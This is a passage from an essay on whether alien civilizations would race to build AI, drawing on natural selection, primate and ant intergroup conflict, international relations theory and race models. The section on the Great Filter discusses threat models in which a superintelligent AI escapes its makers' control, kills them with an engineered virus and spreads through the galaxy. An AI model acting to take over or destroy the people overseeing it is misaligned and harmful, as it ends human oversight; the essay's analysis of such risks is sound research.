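Natural selection is the main reason to expect such parties. It occurs in any population whose members vary, pass on their characteristics, and reproduce more or less successfully because of them, and it doesn't require DNA or even carbon. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum says the first law of a universal biology is that complex life evolves by natural selection. Complexity has to build up in steps, and he knows of no other process that would keep the useful steps and discard the rest. In a Nautilus interview, *Life Beyond Human Has to Play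 by the Rules* (2021), he admits that it is uncomfortable to believe something because nobody can think of an alternative. He adds that even if another mechanism exists, the conditions for natural selection are so general that most planets with life would probably have it too.

Kershenbaum allows an exception for artificial beings designed by an advanced civilization, whose motives might be whatever their makers chose (*How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, a 2021 excerpt from the book in Nautilus). But those makers evolved, or their own makers did, so evolved beings would have been the first to face the problem of building AI safely.

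Any alien engineer therefore very likely had ancestors that competed, but there may not be several independent groups of engineers. On Earth, complex life arose when things that had reproduced separately began to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies, and some insects into colonies. Each step required something that nearly eliminated conflict among the parts. An animal's body, for example, grows from a single cell, so its cells carry the same genes and gain nothing by competing to reproduce. If complexity arises in the same way elsewhere, a complex alien will be made of parts that cooperate closely, and it will compete mainly with others like itself.

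Evolutionary theory doesn't determine how large those wholes can become. Some biologists have imagined a planet where colonies combined into a larger society, each colony specialized and unable to survive without the others. If that process took in the entire species, it would have no rival groups left to race each other to build AI.

The number of independent developers also depends on how much AI costs to build. Suppose a competitive project costs 2 percent of everything a planet produces. The planet could support at most 50 projects, and fewer in practice, because people have other uses for their resources. If a project costs 60 percent, the planet could support only one. Physics and computer science influence the cost, but the number of developers also depends on the size of the economy and how a society divides its wealth.

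### Local success and collective harm

In a popular extension of the evolutionary argument, selection leads to collective disasters because it has no foresight, as with the rats in Alexander's essay on Moloch. The same reasoning applies to companies, countries and ideas, as long as they vary, get copied and succeed to different degrees. Cod crews on the Grand Banks off Newfoundland, for instance, caught as much as they could because a crew that held back would lose income and do little to preserve the stock. The fishery collapsed in the early 1990s.

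Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. Companies and armies may outperform their rivals by handing more decisions to AI systems, and they will copy and extend the systems that bring the most success. Over many rounds of copying, this could favor systems that are good at gaining influence, even if no developer wanted that. The process could operate among developers of any species, but which systems it favors depends on what buyers and governments reward. If they reliably detected dangerous systems and refused to use them, the process would favor safe ones.

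Selection can also favor restraint. Suppose one village of 100 people has 80 careful fishers and 20 reckless ones, and another has 20 careful and 80 reckless. In each village, the reckless fishers leave 10 percent more descendants than the careful ones. But the first village keeps its fish stock, so its careful fishers double, while the careful fishers in the second village only replace themselves.

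| | Careful before | Careful after | Careful share before | Careful share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly careful village** | 80 | 160 | 80% | 78% |
| **Mostly reckless village** | 20 | 20 | 20% | 19% |
| **Both together** | 100 | 180 | 50% | 58% |

Careful people can become a smaller share of each village but a larger share of the whole population, because villages with more careful people grow faster. The effect lasts only if the villages continue to differ, for example because careful people tend to move away and found new villages together. Many animals limit their destructive behavior, and competition between groups may partly explain some of these limits.

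Selection between groups can't prepare a civilization for its first catastrophic technology, because if a planet's only civilization destroys itself, there is no more careful neighbor to replace it. Selection could still produce habits that happen to help, such as a strong aversion to gambling with the whole group, but only if those habits had already helped groups survive smaller dangers.

### Chimpanzees, bonobos and enmity

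The fourth condition, that an actor values a rival's success less than its own, probably holds almost everywhere in a weak form, because natural selection seldom produces creatures that are indifferent between their own success and a stranger's. But the race models need a stronger preference. In the basic model, two teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's take full precautions when enmity, the strength of this preference, is 0.5 or less. Natural selection makes an enmity of exactly zero unlikely, but we can't infer from that whether 0.1 or 0.9 is more typical.

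In a Quanta Magazine interview, *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), Kershenbaum says that much of the cooperation on Earth occurs between relatives, who share genes. He expects aliens to cooperate when both sides benefit, but nobody knows what they have in place of genes. He thinks their family ties and social lives could be completely different from those on Earth.

Even closely related species on Earth can differ greatly in how their groups get along. Chimpanzees and bonobos shared a common ancestor one to two million years ago, and both live in communities of many males and females. Between 1998 and 2008, chimpanzees of the Ngogo community in Uganda killed 21 members of neighboring groups, and in 2009 they expanded their territory by 22 percent. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup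 aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 percent to 8 percent. The supply of fruit in the forest had not increased, so the extra land and the weaker neighbors are the most likely causes. This is direct evidence, though from a single community, that killing rivals can increase reproductive success.

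Chimpanzees can also kill former companions. By 2018 the Ngogo chimpanzee community had split into two groups, and one began attacking the other, according to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026). At least 24 chimpanzees have died, 17 of them infants, and some of the killers had been friendly with their victims for decades. Aaron Sandel, who led the research, suggests that ethnicity and ideology may be less basic to human conflict than people suppose, since chimpanzees have neither. If so, an alien species without nations or religions could still divide into hostile groups.

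Bonobos usually treat outsiders differently. In *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, Samuni and Surbeck (2023) found that unrelated members of two communities in the Congo helped each other without any immediate return. The researchers followed 31 adults for two years and saw them groom outsiders, share food with them and join them against common opponents (Harvard Gazette, *Insight into evolution of cooperation*, 2023). Sixteen percent of alliances and 6 percent of food sharing took place between the communities (Science News Explores, *Bonobos cooperate across social groups*). Only one in seven of the bonobos that gave food to an outsider had the favor returned. Bonobos that cooperated more within their own community were also more likely to form ties with outsiders, mostly those who were cooperative themselves.

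Bonobos are not perfectly peaceful. In August 2024, a coalition from one of these communities attacked a female from the other. Members of the attackers' community then carried her 52-day-old daughter around until the infant died the next day. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes the death as the first of its kind recorded in the species, and as a by-product of the attack rather than its purpose. With one such death in decades of observation, bonobos still differ greatly from chimpanzees.

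The difference may come partly from food. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* links relations between groups to how easily a group can defend its food. Like bonobos, Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins help unrelated outsiders, and Samuni, Connor and colleagues (2026) note in *What can we learn from bonobos and bottlenose dolphins* that neither species defends a range. Both species grow up slowly, form flexible groups and are good at understanding others. With only two species to compare, nobody can tell which of these traits matters most.

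If defensible resources turn neighbors into enemies, even a tolerant species could have trouble with AI. Its members may have lived peacefully while they had little worth defending. A decisive lead in AI is extremely easy to defend because nobody else can take it away. But enmity also depends on what the winner is likely to do. Members of a chimpanzee-like species would have good reason to think a rival with a decisive weapon would kill them, so losing would be about as bad as a disaster and enmity would be close to 1. Members of a bonobo-like species might expect the winner to share, which would make even a permanent loss far less bad than a disaster.

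### Rivalry without a ruler

Alien groups could lack a common authority to enforce agreements. Scholars of international relations call this situation anarchy. Neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz argue that it forces states to provide for their own security, treat one another as potential threats and compete for power. If they are right, anarchy would produce much of the hostility needed for an AI race, whatever the species.

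In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt (1992) disagrees. He accepts that today's states compete for security, but he thinks they learned to do so from their dealings with each other. Anarchy means only that nothing prevents an attack, so something else must cause one. Wendt points out that the United States worried about Soviet missiles and not about British ones, and that American military power means different things to Canada and to Cuba. The distribution of weapons can't explain this, because friends and enemies can own the same weapons. According to E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, Wendt reasons that selfish states already have a history together, and that states meeting for the first time would not yet be in a security dilemma.

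For premise 6, the existence of independent powers is a separate condition from enmity between them. An alien planet could have dozens of independent powers and no world government, and those powers could still regard each other much as Canada and the United States do. They would satisfy the fifth condition without having enough enmity to race.

Neorealists reply with a structural argument, which Wendt also describes, that states that don't look after themselves get driven out of the system. A single aggressor can then make every state competitive, because its neighbors have to arm or disappear. If thirty states each have an independent 5 percent chance of becoming aggressive, the chance that at least one does is about 79 percent. E-International Relations adds, much as Jervis did, that a state's intentions can change quickly for domestic reasons.

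This reply is weaker for ordinary states than it first appears. Costa Rica has survived since abolishing its army in 1948. Peaceful states can form alliances and, if there are enough of them, drive out an aggressor. Selection works against weak states, but friendly states aren't always weak. The reply is much stronger when a technology gives permanent victory to whoever gets it first, because an alliance formed afterward is too late. How far Wendt's more hopeful view applies to AI therefore depends on how decisive the technology is, which may be similar on every planet.

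The same physical limits that make caution harder may also help with enforcement. If powerful AI needs huge data centers on every world, the monitoring that Katzke and Futerman propose could work on most planets, because the centers' energy use and heat are hard to hide.

These grounds make some conditions much more probable than others, and invented numbers can show how much that matters. Suppose that being first brings an advantage in 95 percent of technological civilizations, that precautions slow development in 95 percent, and that several independent actors can build AI in 80 percent. Suppose also that rivals are hostile enough to cut corners in half of them, and that nobody can enforce an agreement in half. If the conditions are independent, all five hold in only 18 percent of civilizations. Being certain of the first three would raise the figure only to 25 percent. That figure could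 reach 50 percent if hostility and the lack of enforcement always occurred together, and hostile groups probably do find it harder to create an enforcer. But premise 6 requires all five to hold in more than half of civilizations. On these numbers, it would depend on hostility and the lack of enforcement, the two conditions we can infer least about from physics and natural selection.

### Could AI explain the empty sky?

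Astronomers could in principle provide direct evidence about other civilizations, which arguments about apes or states cannot. They have searched for signals and large structures from other civilizations for more than 60 years without finding any. Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that something must make it extraordinarily unlikely for dead matter to become life that spreads through space. This Great Filter could come early, such as at the origin of life, or late, after a civilization has developed advanced technology.

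In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes that AI is a late filter. He assumes that technological civilizations arise in our galaxy and that all of them develop AI early. Rival groups might weaponize AI and start a nuclear war even before it outperformed its makers at everything. If a civilization survived that, a superintelligent AI might find its makers a nuisance and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. A civilization spread over several planets would be safer, but Garrett expects AI to advance much faster than space travel everywhere, as it has on Earth.

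He estimates that civilizations therefore last only 100 to 200 years after they begin to use radio. The number detectable at any time, N, is the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by their average lifetime, L. With optimistic values for how often life and intelligence arise, one appears in the galaxy every hundred years, so

N = 0.01 × L.

If technological civilizations last only 100 to 200 years, N is between 1 and 2, and it would not be surprising that astronomers have found nothing. In the Nautilus interview, Kershenbaum also guesses that such civilizations don't last long, though he gives no mechanism.

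A small share of long-lived civilizations would greatly change Garrett's result. Suppose that 99 percent of civilizations last 200 years and 1 percent last 10 million. The average lifetime is then about 100,000 years, and at Garrett's optimistic rate of formation, there should be about 1,000 civilizations in the galaxy now. The same rate would have produced about 50 million civilizations over the past five billion years. AI would have to destroy more than 99.999998 percent of them for the expected number of survivors to be less than one.

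Scott Alexander (2014) objects in *Don't fear the Filter* that a filter would have to stop nearly every civilization. Global warming might destroy many, but some would control their emissions or reach space first. He doubts that even unfriendly AI would stop nearly all of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly argues in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that nuclear war and environmental collapse are implausible explanations for the silence of a million very different civilizations.

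The objection is especially serious for races, because a race depends on how many rivals there are, how hostile they are and whether anyone can stop them, all of which could vary between planets. Garrett expects regulation to fail because nations have different priorities, some will bend the rules, and research is spread among many people. These reasons describe Earth in the 2020s, and he gives no separate argument that they apply to other worlds. A technical obstacle would be a better candidate for a filter with almost no exceptions. If aligning a superintelligent AI were practically impossible, every civilization that built one would lose control of it, with or without a race, although a civilization that never built one would still avoid this outcome.

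Settling other planets may not help as much as Garrett hopes. He suggests that distant outposts could be isolated test sites for AI, and that survivors could learn from one planet's disaster. But each independent outpost is another place where someone might wrongly judge a system to be safe, as in the unilateralist's curse. The AI that destroyed one planet might also travel to the next.

That possibility leads to a second objection, which Katja Grace raised in 2010 and which gives *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* its title (UFAI is short for unfriendly AI). An AI capable of destroying its makers might well spread through the galaxy, gathering energy and materials for its own goals. Alien astronomers would then see the AI instead of the civilization that built it. Garrett agrees that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread across the galaxy, but he answers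 that the disaster, such as a nuclear war, may destroy them too. AI would then have to eliminate nearly all civilizations and also nearly always fail to expand. If one in a thousand of the 50 million civilizations produced an AI that spread, 50,000 AIs would have done so.

An AI might not aim to expand, or might expand without leaving traces that telescopes can detect. Very fast expansion would also be hard to detect before it arrived, which is the idea behind the title of Aaronson's essay. An AI that set out from 50,000 light-years away at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive only about 500 years after the first light from its departure. Astronomers' observations are also subject to a selection effect, because they can be made only from places that no hostile AI has reached.

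The silence is therefore weak evidence about whether races usually end in disaster. Premise 6 is only about most civilizations. Even if 60 percent of Garrett's 50 million civilizations had destroyed themselves, 20 million would have survived, and something else would have to explain the silence.

A simpler explanation for the empty sky might be that technological civilizations rarely arise. *The Great Filter isn't magic either* points out that an empty sky is evidence that a filter exists, but not of whether it is early or late, because either would leave the sky empty. Garrett notes that many biologists put the chance of life and intelligence arising on a suitable planet far below the one in ten he assumes in his optimistic estimate. If the chance is one in ten billion, the expected number of technological civilizations in our galaxy over the past five billion years is 0.05, and there would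 probably have been nobody else to build an AI.

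## Eusocial species and hive minds

Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, guessed in 2022 that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He thinks a fair number of species would be smarter, more coherent or better coordinated than humans at the same level of technology. His example is a hive-mind species, which he says would probably find alignment easier because it "wouldn't need to rush".

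Soares calls the estimate a wild guess and says he has hardly any argument for it beyond a sense that the problem is hard, but not that hard. He would be inclined to give a lower number if humanity, the only technological species anyone has observed, didn't seem so determined to destroy itself. The estimate covers every way of losing control of AI, so it doesn't indicate how often a race would be the cause.

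The argument about hive minds is that a single decision-maker has no rivals to race. But nobody has observed a hive mind, and the closest things on Earth are colonies of ants, bees, termites and a few mammal species.

### Colonies and hive minds

Biologists call a species eusocial if it lives in colonies where generations overlap, members care for the young together, and some members breed while others help. A eusocial colony isn't necessarily a hive mind, which would act as a single decision-maker. A honeybee queen, for example, lays eggs but doesn't direct the workers.

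Colonies get things done through many small responses by individuals. Chorost (2015), in *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?*, gives the example of an ant that finds food and leaves a scent trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and add scent to it until the food is gone. The colony behaves as if it remembered where the food was, although no ant has a plan for the whole colony.

Some entomologists compare colonies to organisms. Moffett (2012), in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, defines a superorganism as a society whose members can't permanently leave, except breeders that leave to found new societies. Ants recognize colony members by chemicals on their body surface, and they avoid or kill ants that carry different ones, much as an immune system attacks foreign cells. This definition concerns who belongs to the colony and doesn't require the members to want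 the same things or follow one plan.

A eusocial civilization could therefore have as many separate decision-makers as a human one. It would be safer from races only if something else, such as close kinship, kept those decision-makers from competing.

### Kinship and enmity

Evolutionary biologists explain much of the workers' self-sacrifice with a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964. Natural selection favors helping a relative if

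rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result. Relatedness, r, is the degree to which the two share genes beyond the population average, from 0 for unrelated individuals to 1 for clones.

Suppose a female can give up two offspring of her own so that her sister can raise three more. In most animals, full siblings have an r of 0.5, so rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. That is less than the two offspring she gives up, so selection doesn't favor helping. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilized eggs and have only one set of genes, all of which they pass on to every daughter. This system, called haplodiploidy, gives full sisters an r of 0.75. For the same trade, rb is then 2.25, and selection favors helping.

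Relatedness can also stand in for enmity in the basic race model. This is an illustration, not a published result. In the model, a team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does. If a team valued a relative's victory at r times its own, then 1 − e would equal r, so

e = 1 − r.

With five teams that know nothing about capabilities and μ = 1, each team's safety level is 1/(5e), capped at 1. The chance of disaster then depends on how closely the teams are related.

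| Rival teams | Relatedness (r) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Full sisters in a haplodiploid species | 0.75 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Full siblings in most other species | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 1 | 80% |

The teams take full precautions if r is at least 0.8. As with other rivals, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For haplodiploid sisters, the risk is 20 percent if no team knows any capabilities, 45 percent if all capabilities are public, and 58 percent if each team knows only its own.

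This account of enmity is incomplete because Hamilton's rule describes which behavior spreads over many generations, and intelligent beings can care about a rival's success for reasons other than kinship. Bonobos, for example, help unrelated outsiders, and people adopt children. No species would have had time to evolve instincts about AI in particular.

The value of r must also describe the relationship *between* the rival teams. If each colony built its own AI, it wouldn't matter for the race that workers in the same colony were sisters.

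Even clones could disagree about whether a system was safe, which would expose them to the unilateralist's curse. Few colonies are perfectly genetically uniform, either. In some ant species that reproduce without mating, colonies contain more than one genetic line, and lines of cheaters can spread from colony to colony like a contagious cancer.

Finally, the formula ignores enforcement, which turns out to matter a great deal in real colonies.

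### Why honeybee workers rarely cheat

Many workers in a honeybee colony are only half-sisters. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008) reports that a queen mates with about ten males, so the average relatedness among her workers is only 0.3. In the illustration, five teams with that relatedness would face a 71 percent chance of disaster.

The conflict among workers is mostly over who lays eggs. A worker can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males, and she is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's sons or another worker's. But if every worker laid eggs, nobody would do the work and the colony would die. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many workers should lay eggs if nothing stopped them.

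In a large colony where L workers only lay eggs and W workers keep the colony running, most of the males are workers' sons.

- A worker that starts laying gains about (1 − r)/L. Her sons, each worth 1 to her, take a share of about 1/L of the places that would have gone to males worth r to her on average.
- She also loses about 2r/W. The colony has lost a worker, so it raises a fraction 1/W fewer young queens and males, and she values each of these two groups at r.

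The two are equal when the share of workers that lay eggs is

(1 − r)/(1 + r).

If kinship were the only restraint, 14 percent of workers would lay eggs at a relatedness of r = 0.75, and 54 percent would at r = 0.3, the approximate value for honeybees. In honeybee colonies with a queen, the actual figure is between 0.01 and 0.1 percent.

Most of the difference comes from policing. Honeybee workers find and eat eggs that other workers have laid, so a worker gains little by laying them. When a colony loses its queen and can't replace her, the policing stops and the workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies out. About 40 percent of workers then lay eggs, which is fairly close to the predicted 54 percent. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared honeybees with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing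 was more effective.

Close kinship can go with more cheating. In colonies without a queen, fewer workers lay eggs in the species whose workers are more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In colonies with a queen, the pattern is reversed, probably because close relatives have less reason to police each other. A worker has a relatedness of 0.25 to the queen's sons. If the queen mated once, the worker's relatedness to a sister's son is 0.375, so she would rather have nephews than brothers. If the queen mated with ten males, it is about 0.15 on average, and the worker does better by eating the nephew's egg.

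Kinship doesn't fully explain which species police, though, because workers also police in some species whose queens mate once, such as the European hornet. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that policing also reduces the effort a colony wastes when its workers compete to breed, and that biologists have paid too little attention to this benefit.

Policing is encouraging for a civilization that fears a race. It removes the fifth condition, that nobody can enforce an agreement, and needs no ruler because any worker can eat another worker's egg. *When Resistance Is Useless* finds that individuals in a policed society are also less tempted to act selfishly, and predicts that the same is true of other societies.

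But workers can police cheating only if they can detect it and reach the cheat. In most stingless bees, the adults control which larvae become queens by controlling how much food each one gets. In the genus *Melipona*, queens and workers grow to the same size in identical sealed cells, so the adults can't interfere. Up to a fifth of the female larvae become queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year, and the workers kill the surplus queens after they emerge. This is a coordination failure among full sisters. The colony would do better if nearly all of them became workers, but each larva might gain more by becoming a queen.

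Some cheats evade policing. Some parasitic Cape honeybees lay eggs that workers don't destroy, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker-sized cells grow into miniature queens. These make up 86 percent of queens reared but head only 22 percent of colonies, so this evasion succeeds only occasionally.

A colony can survive such failures, because one missed egg does little harm and workers can eat the next one. Policing would protect a civilization from dangerous AI only if its members could find a secret project before it was finished, because they might not be able to recover from missing one.

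### Fights over the throne

Naked mole-rats, African rodents that live underground, are harder to reconcile with the idea that kinship prevents conflict. *DNA "fingerprinting" reveals high levels of inbreeding in colonies* estimates an average relatedness of 0.81 within four wild-caught colonies. That gives an enmity of 0.19, just low enough for five teams to take full precautions.

Yet these animals kill each other over who will breed. A colony usually has one breeding female, the queen, who keeps the others from reproducing. *Killing behaviors in rodents* reports that when she dies, the highest-ranking females may fight to the death to replace her, and it also describes a queen killed by her daughter. In one captive colony, a challenge to the queen ended with seven females, including the queen, and five males dead. WBHM (2026) reports that a war of succession at the National Zoo in Washington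 has continued for more than two years, with calm periods of two or three months between outbreaks.

The size of the prize helps explain this. By Hamilton's reckoning, a female that steps aside for a relative with an r of 0.81 loses only 19 percent of what she would have gained by winning. But a healthy queen can have a litter of six to ten pups every 80 days or so, for many years, so 19 percent is still a large number of offspring. A female with little prospect of breeding also has little to lose by fighting. Even low enmity may not prevent a fight when the prize is large and the contestants have little to lose.

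These fights are an imperfect test because they endanger individuals more than the colony, whereas a disaster in the race model ruins the winner and the losers alike. Mole-rats that fight over which of them becomes queen might still hold back from something that would kill the whole colony, if they understood the danger.

Succession can also be peaceful. Abeywardena, Schraibman and colleagues (2026), in *Peaceful queen succession in the naked mole rat*, followed a captive colony at the Salk Institute for more than six years. After the researchers moved the colony to a new building, the queen went almost a year without giving birth. One of her daughters later began to breed alongside her, and after that daughter died, another became the only breeder. The researchers saw no fighting, but a single captive colony can't show how often succession is peaceful.

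When a colony of the other eusocial mole-rat, the Damaraland mole-rat, loses its queen, it breaks up instead of going to war. According to *Stress in an underground empire*, no female takes over from within. The members leave, probably after the next good rain.

### War between colonies

Even if a colony keeps the peace among its members, how it treats other colonies matters for an AI race. The Argentine ant is probably the best-studied example of relations between colonies. People have accidentally carried it from South America to much of the world, where its colonies can keep spreading into new nests as long as conditions allow. Biologists call the largest colonies supercolonies.

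For *Evolution of supercolonies* (2002), Giraud, Pedersen and Keller collected ants from 33 places along about 6,000 km of European coast, from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain. They put pairs of workers from different places in a small vial for ten minutes to see whether they would fight. The ants belonged to two supercolonies. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, even if they came from opposite ends of the coast. Pairing workers from different supercolonies led to a death in 98 percent of trials. After 18 months in the laboratory, members of the two supercolonies still killed each other, even though all the workers tested had grown up there under the same conditions.

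The same thing happens outdoors. Moffett writes that the largest supercolony in California extends for 1,000 km and might contain a trillion ants. Near San Diego, it meets smaller rivals along borders that are only centimeters wide but run for kilometers. In *When supercolonies collide*, Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues (2006) found abrupt boundaries at all 16 contact zones they studied, nine of which they visited every week for six months. Seethaler (2006) reports in *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin* that Thomas collected dead workers along short stretches of the borders and estimated that fighting around one of the smaller colonies had killed at least 15 million ants in those six months.

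That is about 2.5 million deaths a month. But if the largest supercolony does have a trillion members, it could have suffered all 15 million deaths and lost only 0.0015 percent of its population, so it could keep up a war like this almost indefinitely.

Thomas, Payne-Makris and Suarez (2007), in *Contact between supercolonies elevates aggression in Argentine ants*, found that aggression rose when rival colonies could interact and fell after the researchers separated them. This is the opposite of what biologists call the "dear enemy" effect, in which some territorial animals are less aggressive toward familiar neighbors than toward strangers. In the field experiment in *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, none of the diets significantly reduced attacks on foreign ants that ate the same food.

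### Peace without close family

The peace inside an Argentine ant supercolony doesn't depend on close family ties. Giraud and colleagues describe the relatedness between nestmates as effectively zero. If we treated this low relatedness as enmity, five teams from the same supercolony would fall in the last row of the table, with an 80 percent chance of disaster, even though these ants never fight each other.

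The 2009 review *Unicolonial ants* resolves part of the puzzle by looking at a larger scale. Relatedness measures genetic similarity beyond the population average, so it depends on which population is used for comparison. Two workers from the same nest are no more alike than two random members of their supercolony, but they are much more alike than members of different supercolonies. They therefore count as unrelated when the competition is within their supercolony, but as related when it is with another supercolony. Thomas and colleagues compared sites using a measure of genetic difference that runs from 0 to 1, and found an average of 0.08 within supercolonies and 0.29 between them.

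Competition between supercolonies may also keep the peace within each one. In Argentina, supercolonies are only 25 to 500 meters across. *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range* (Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues, 2009) compares samples from 1999 and 2005 and estimates that about a third of supercolonies are replaced by others each year. *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) argues that this competition limits the spread of selfish mutants, because a supercolony that contains them is likely to lose.

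A supercolony that covers hundreds of kilometers and meets few rivals of similar size has less of this protection. *Unicolonial ants* predicts that workers' cooperative behavior will eventually decay in such colonies, and calls these species an evolutionary dead end despite their short-term success. A hive that conquered its planet might face the same problem. But the decay takes many generations, so a civilization could build AI long before it mattered.

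A supercolony is also far from being a hive mind. Moffett quotes the biologist Deborah Gordon, who denies that any single giant colony stretches for miles. He replies that ants from distant nests form one society because they accept each other at once as members. Both could be right about what matters for AI, because ants can recognize each other as members without following a shared plan. Ants in San Francisco can't influence what ants in San Diego do. If a civilization had this structure, each distant nest could decide for itself whether a system was safe to deploy, so deployment would depend on the most optimistic nest.

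### A race between colonies

If ants are a good guide, eusociality moves the race to the level of colonies. Several colonies could build AI, each would prefer its own success, and there would be no higher authority to enforce an agreement. In the basic model, five unrelated colonies would face the same 80 percent risk as five unrelated humans, however loyal each colony's workers were.

Cooperation inside a colony can also make it a stronger rival. Moffett describes in *Scientific American* how marauder ant workers of different sizes do different jobs in battle, which lets the colony fight more efficiently and with less loss. A eusocial civilization might organize a crash program to build AI just as efficiently.

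A eusocial civilization might also lack some of the checks that human societies have. Rotblat could leave the atomic bomb project, and Pasechnik could defect from the Soviet biological weapons program, but ants can't move to another colony. If members of an intelligent species couldn't either, a colony would have no defectors to reveal its secrets, and its rivals would find it harder to verify that it was keeping an agreement.

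On the other hand, colonies of this kind could be very large, so there might be few of them. Moffett points out that most vertebrate societies have at most about 100 members because the members must know each other individually. Ants only need to recognize a shared smell, and humans use other markers of membership, so their societies can grow almost without limit. If only two supercolonies divided a planet, the risk in the basic model would fall to 50 percent, even at maximum enmity.

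The comparison with ants is limited because ants can't propose a truce, offer to trade or consider the losses from a war. An intelligent eusocial species might do all three, and its colonies might come to treat each other more like Canada and the United States than like the warring ant colonies near San Diego. The evidence from ants supports the narrower conclusion that even extreme cooperation within groups doesn't by itself produce cooperation between them.

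### Could a eusocial species build technology?

Ants and bees have lived in colonies for tens of millions of years without inventing anything. Chorost asks whether social insects on another planet could invent things, assuming each insect's brain would be too small for serious thought. Any intelligence would then have to come from how the insects interacted.

Chorost's first answer is that a colony of separate insects could not develop a civilization, because it has nowhere to keep long-term memories. The information in a scent trail is lost when the trail evaporates. Chorost thinks a civilization needs language, and a language needs a large stock of words that lasts for years and that its speakers can add to or change.

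He then imagines how evolution might solve the problem. Larvae stay in one place, often in the cells of a comb, and can detect chemicals with their feet and antennae. Suppose some larvae pushed their feet and antennae through the wax walls and touched their neighbors. If they could pass signals and adjust how strongly they responded, they would form a network rather like the one between nerve cells in a brain. The network would need to be useful from the start. In some species, larvae already digest food for the adults, so larvae that shared information about what the colony needed might produce better food. Over many generations, the larvae that digest the colony's food could come to function as its brain.

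Chorost also describes a planet where this might be an advantage. GJ 832 c, 16 light-years away, may have strong gravity and a narrow temperate zone between extreme heat and cold. Large animals would struggle there, but insects might not. Colonies in different zones could trade water for nectar or nectar for fungus, and those that remembered who had traded what, and for how much, would do best. Their trading signals might grow into a language.

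Chorost calls this a just-so story and says he is arguing only that it is possible. The story requires a long series of steps, each of which has to benefit the colony before the next one occurs, and several of the planet's features are guesses. It answers the claim that insects could never form a civilization, but it gives no reason to expect many such civilizations.

Each of Chorost's colonies would be close to a true hive mind, because its larvae are joined into one brain. But there would be many colonies, so each could still have rivals. In his account, language develops because the colonies deal with each other. Trade gives a colony some interest in its partners' survival, which might lower enmity. In the basic model, five teams take full precautions when enmity is 0.2. Whether enmity between colonies would fall that far depends on how much a colony would lose if a partner won the race.

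A eusocial species could also have members that are intelligent as individuals. Naked mole-rats show that a colony with a queen and helpers doesn't require tiny brains. They also live much longer than other rodents of their size, which gives them more time for learning and teaching. According to *Killing behaviors in rodents*, many live past 30. In a technological species descended from animals like these, individuals would think for themselves and have their own interests. Relatives would compete for power, and they might fight wars of succession over who controlled the AI project.

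In an online discussion about which civilizations might avoid extinction, one participant found the idea of a rational hive implausible and claimed that no such species would get anywhere near present human technology. One reason to agree is that invention depends on individuals trying different things, often against the advice of everyone around them. Perfectly obedient workers would only keep doing what they already did. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food, but no ant invented farming, and natural selection produced the behavior over a very long time.

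The objection is weaker if the hives compete. Another participant in the discussion imagined a planet with as many hives as early humans had people, each led by a queen with human-level intelligence. The queens could differ from one another, copy each other's successes and invent things to get ahead, even if their workers never had an original thought. Eventually a world war would leave one queen alive and in command of the planet, making her hive a singleton.

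This explains how hives might innovate, but it assumes they have rivals, which a hive mind was supposed to lack. Intelligent queens would resemble absolute monarchs with unusually loyal subjects. If they became able to build AI before the final war, they could race to do so, and Soares's reason for thinking that a hive species needn't rush would no longer apply.

The war might also never produce a single winner. Argentine ant supercolonies in their native range constantly destroy or replace each other, but new ones take the place of those that disappear. If one queen did win early, her species would no longer have the competition that drove it to invent. In the original version of the story, the last hive stays at the level of technology it had when the war ended. Such a hive would be safe from an AI race, but possibly because it would never build AI.

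## Civilizations under a single authority

A hive that had conquered its planet would be a singleton, but a civilization can have one without hives. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as having a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and must control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

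Very different arrangements fit this definition. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. It could also exist without a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favor other followers. Once enough people accept the code and can detect violations, everyone else is better off joining, so it might spread to the whole population. The code would be a singleton if it coordinated behavior across the whole world. The inhabitants of a singleton could still pursue many different goals, as people do in a liberal democracy.

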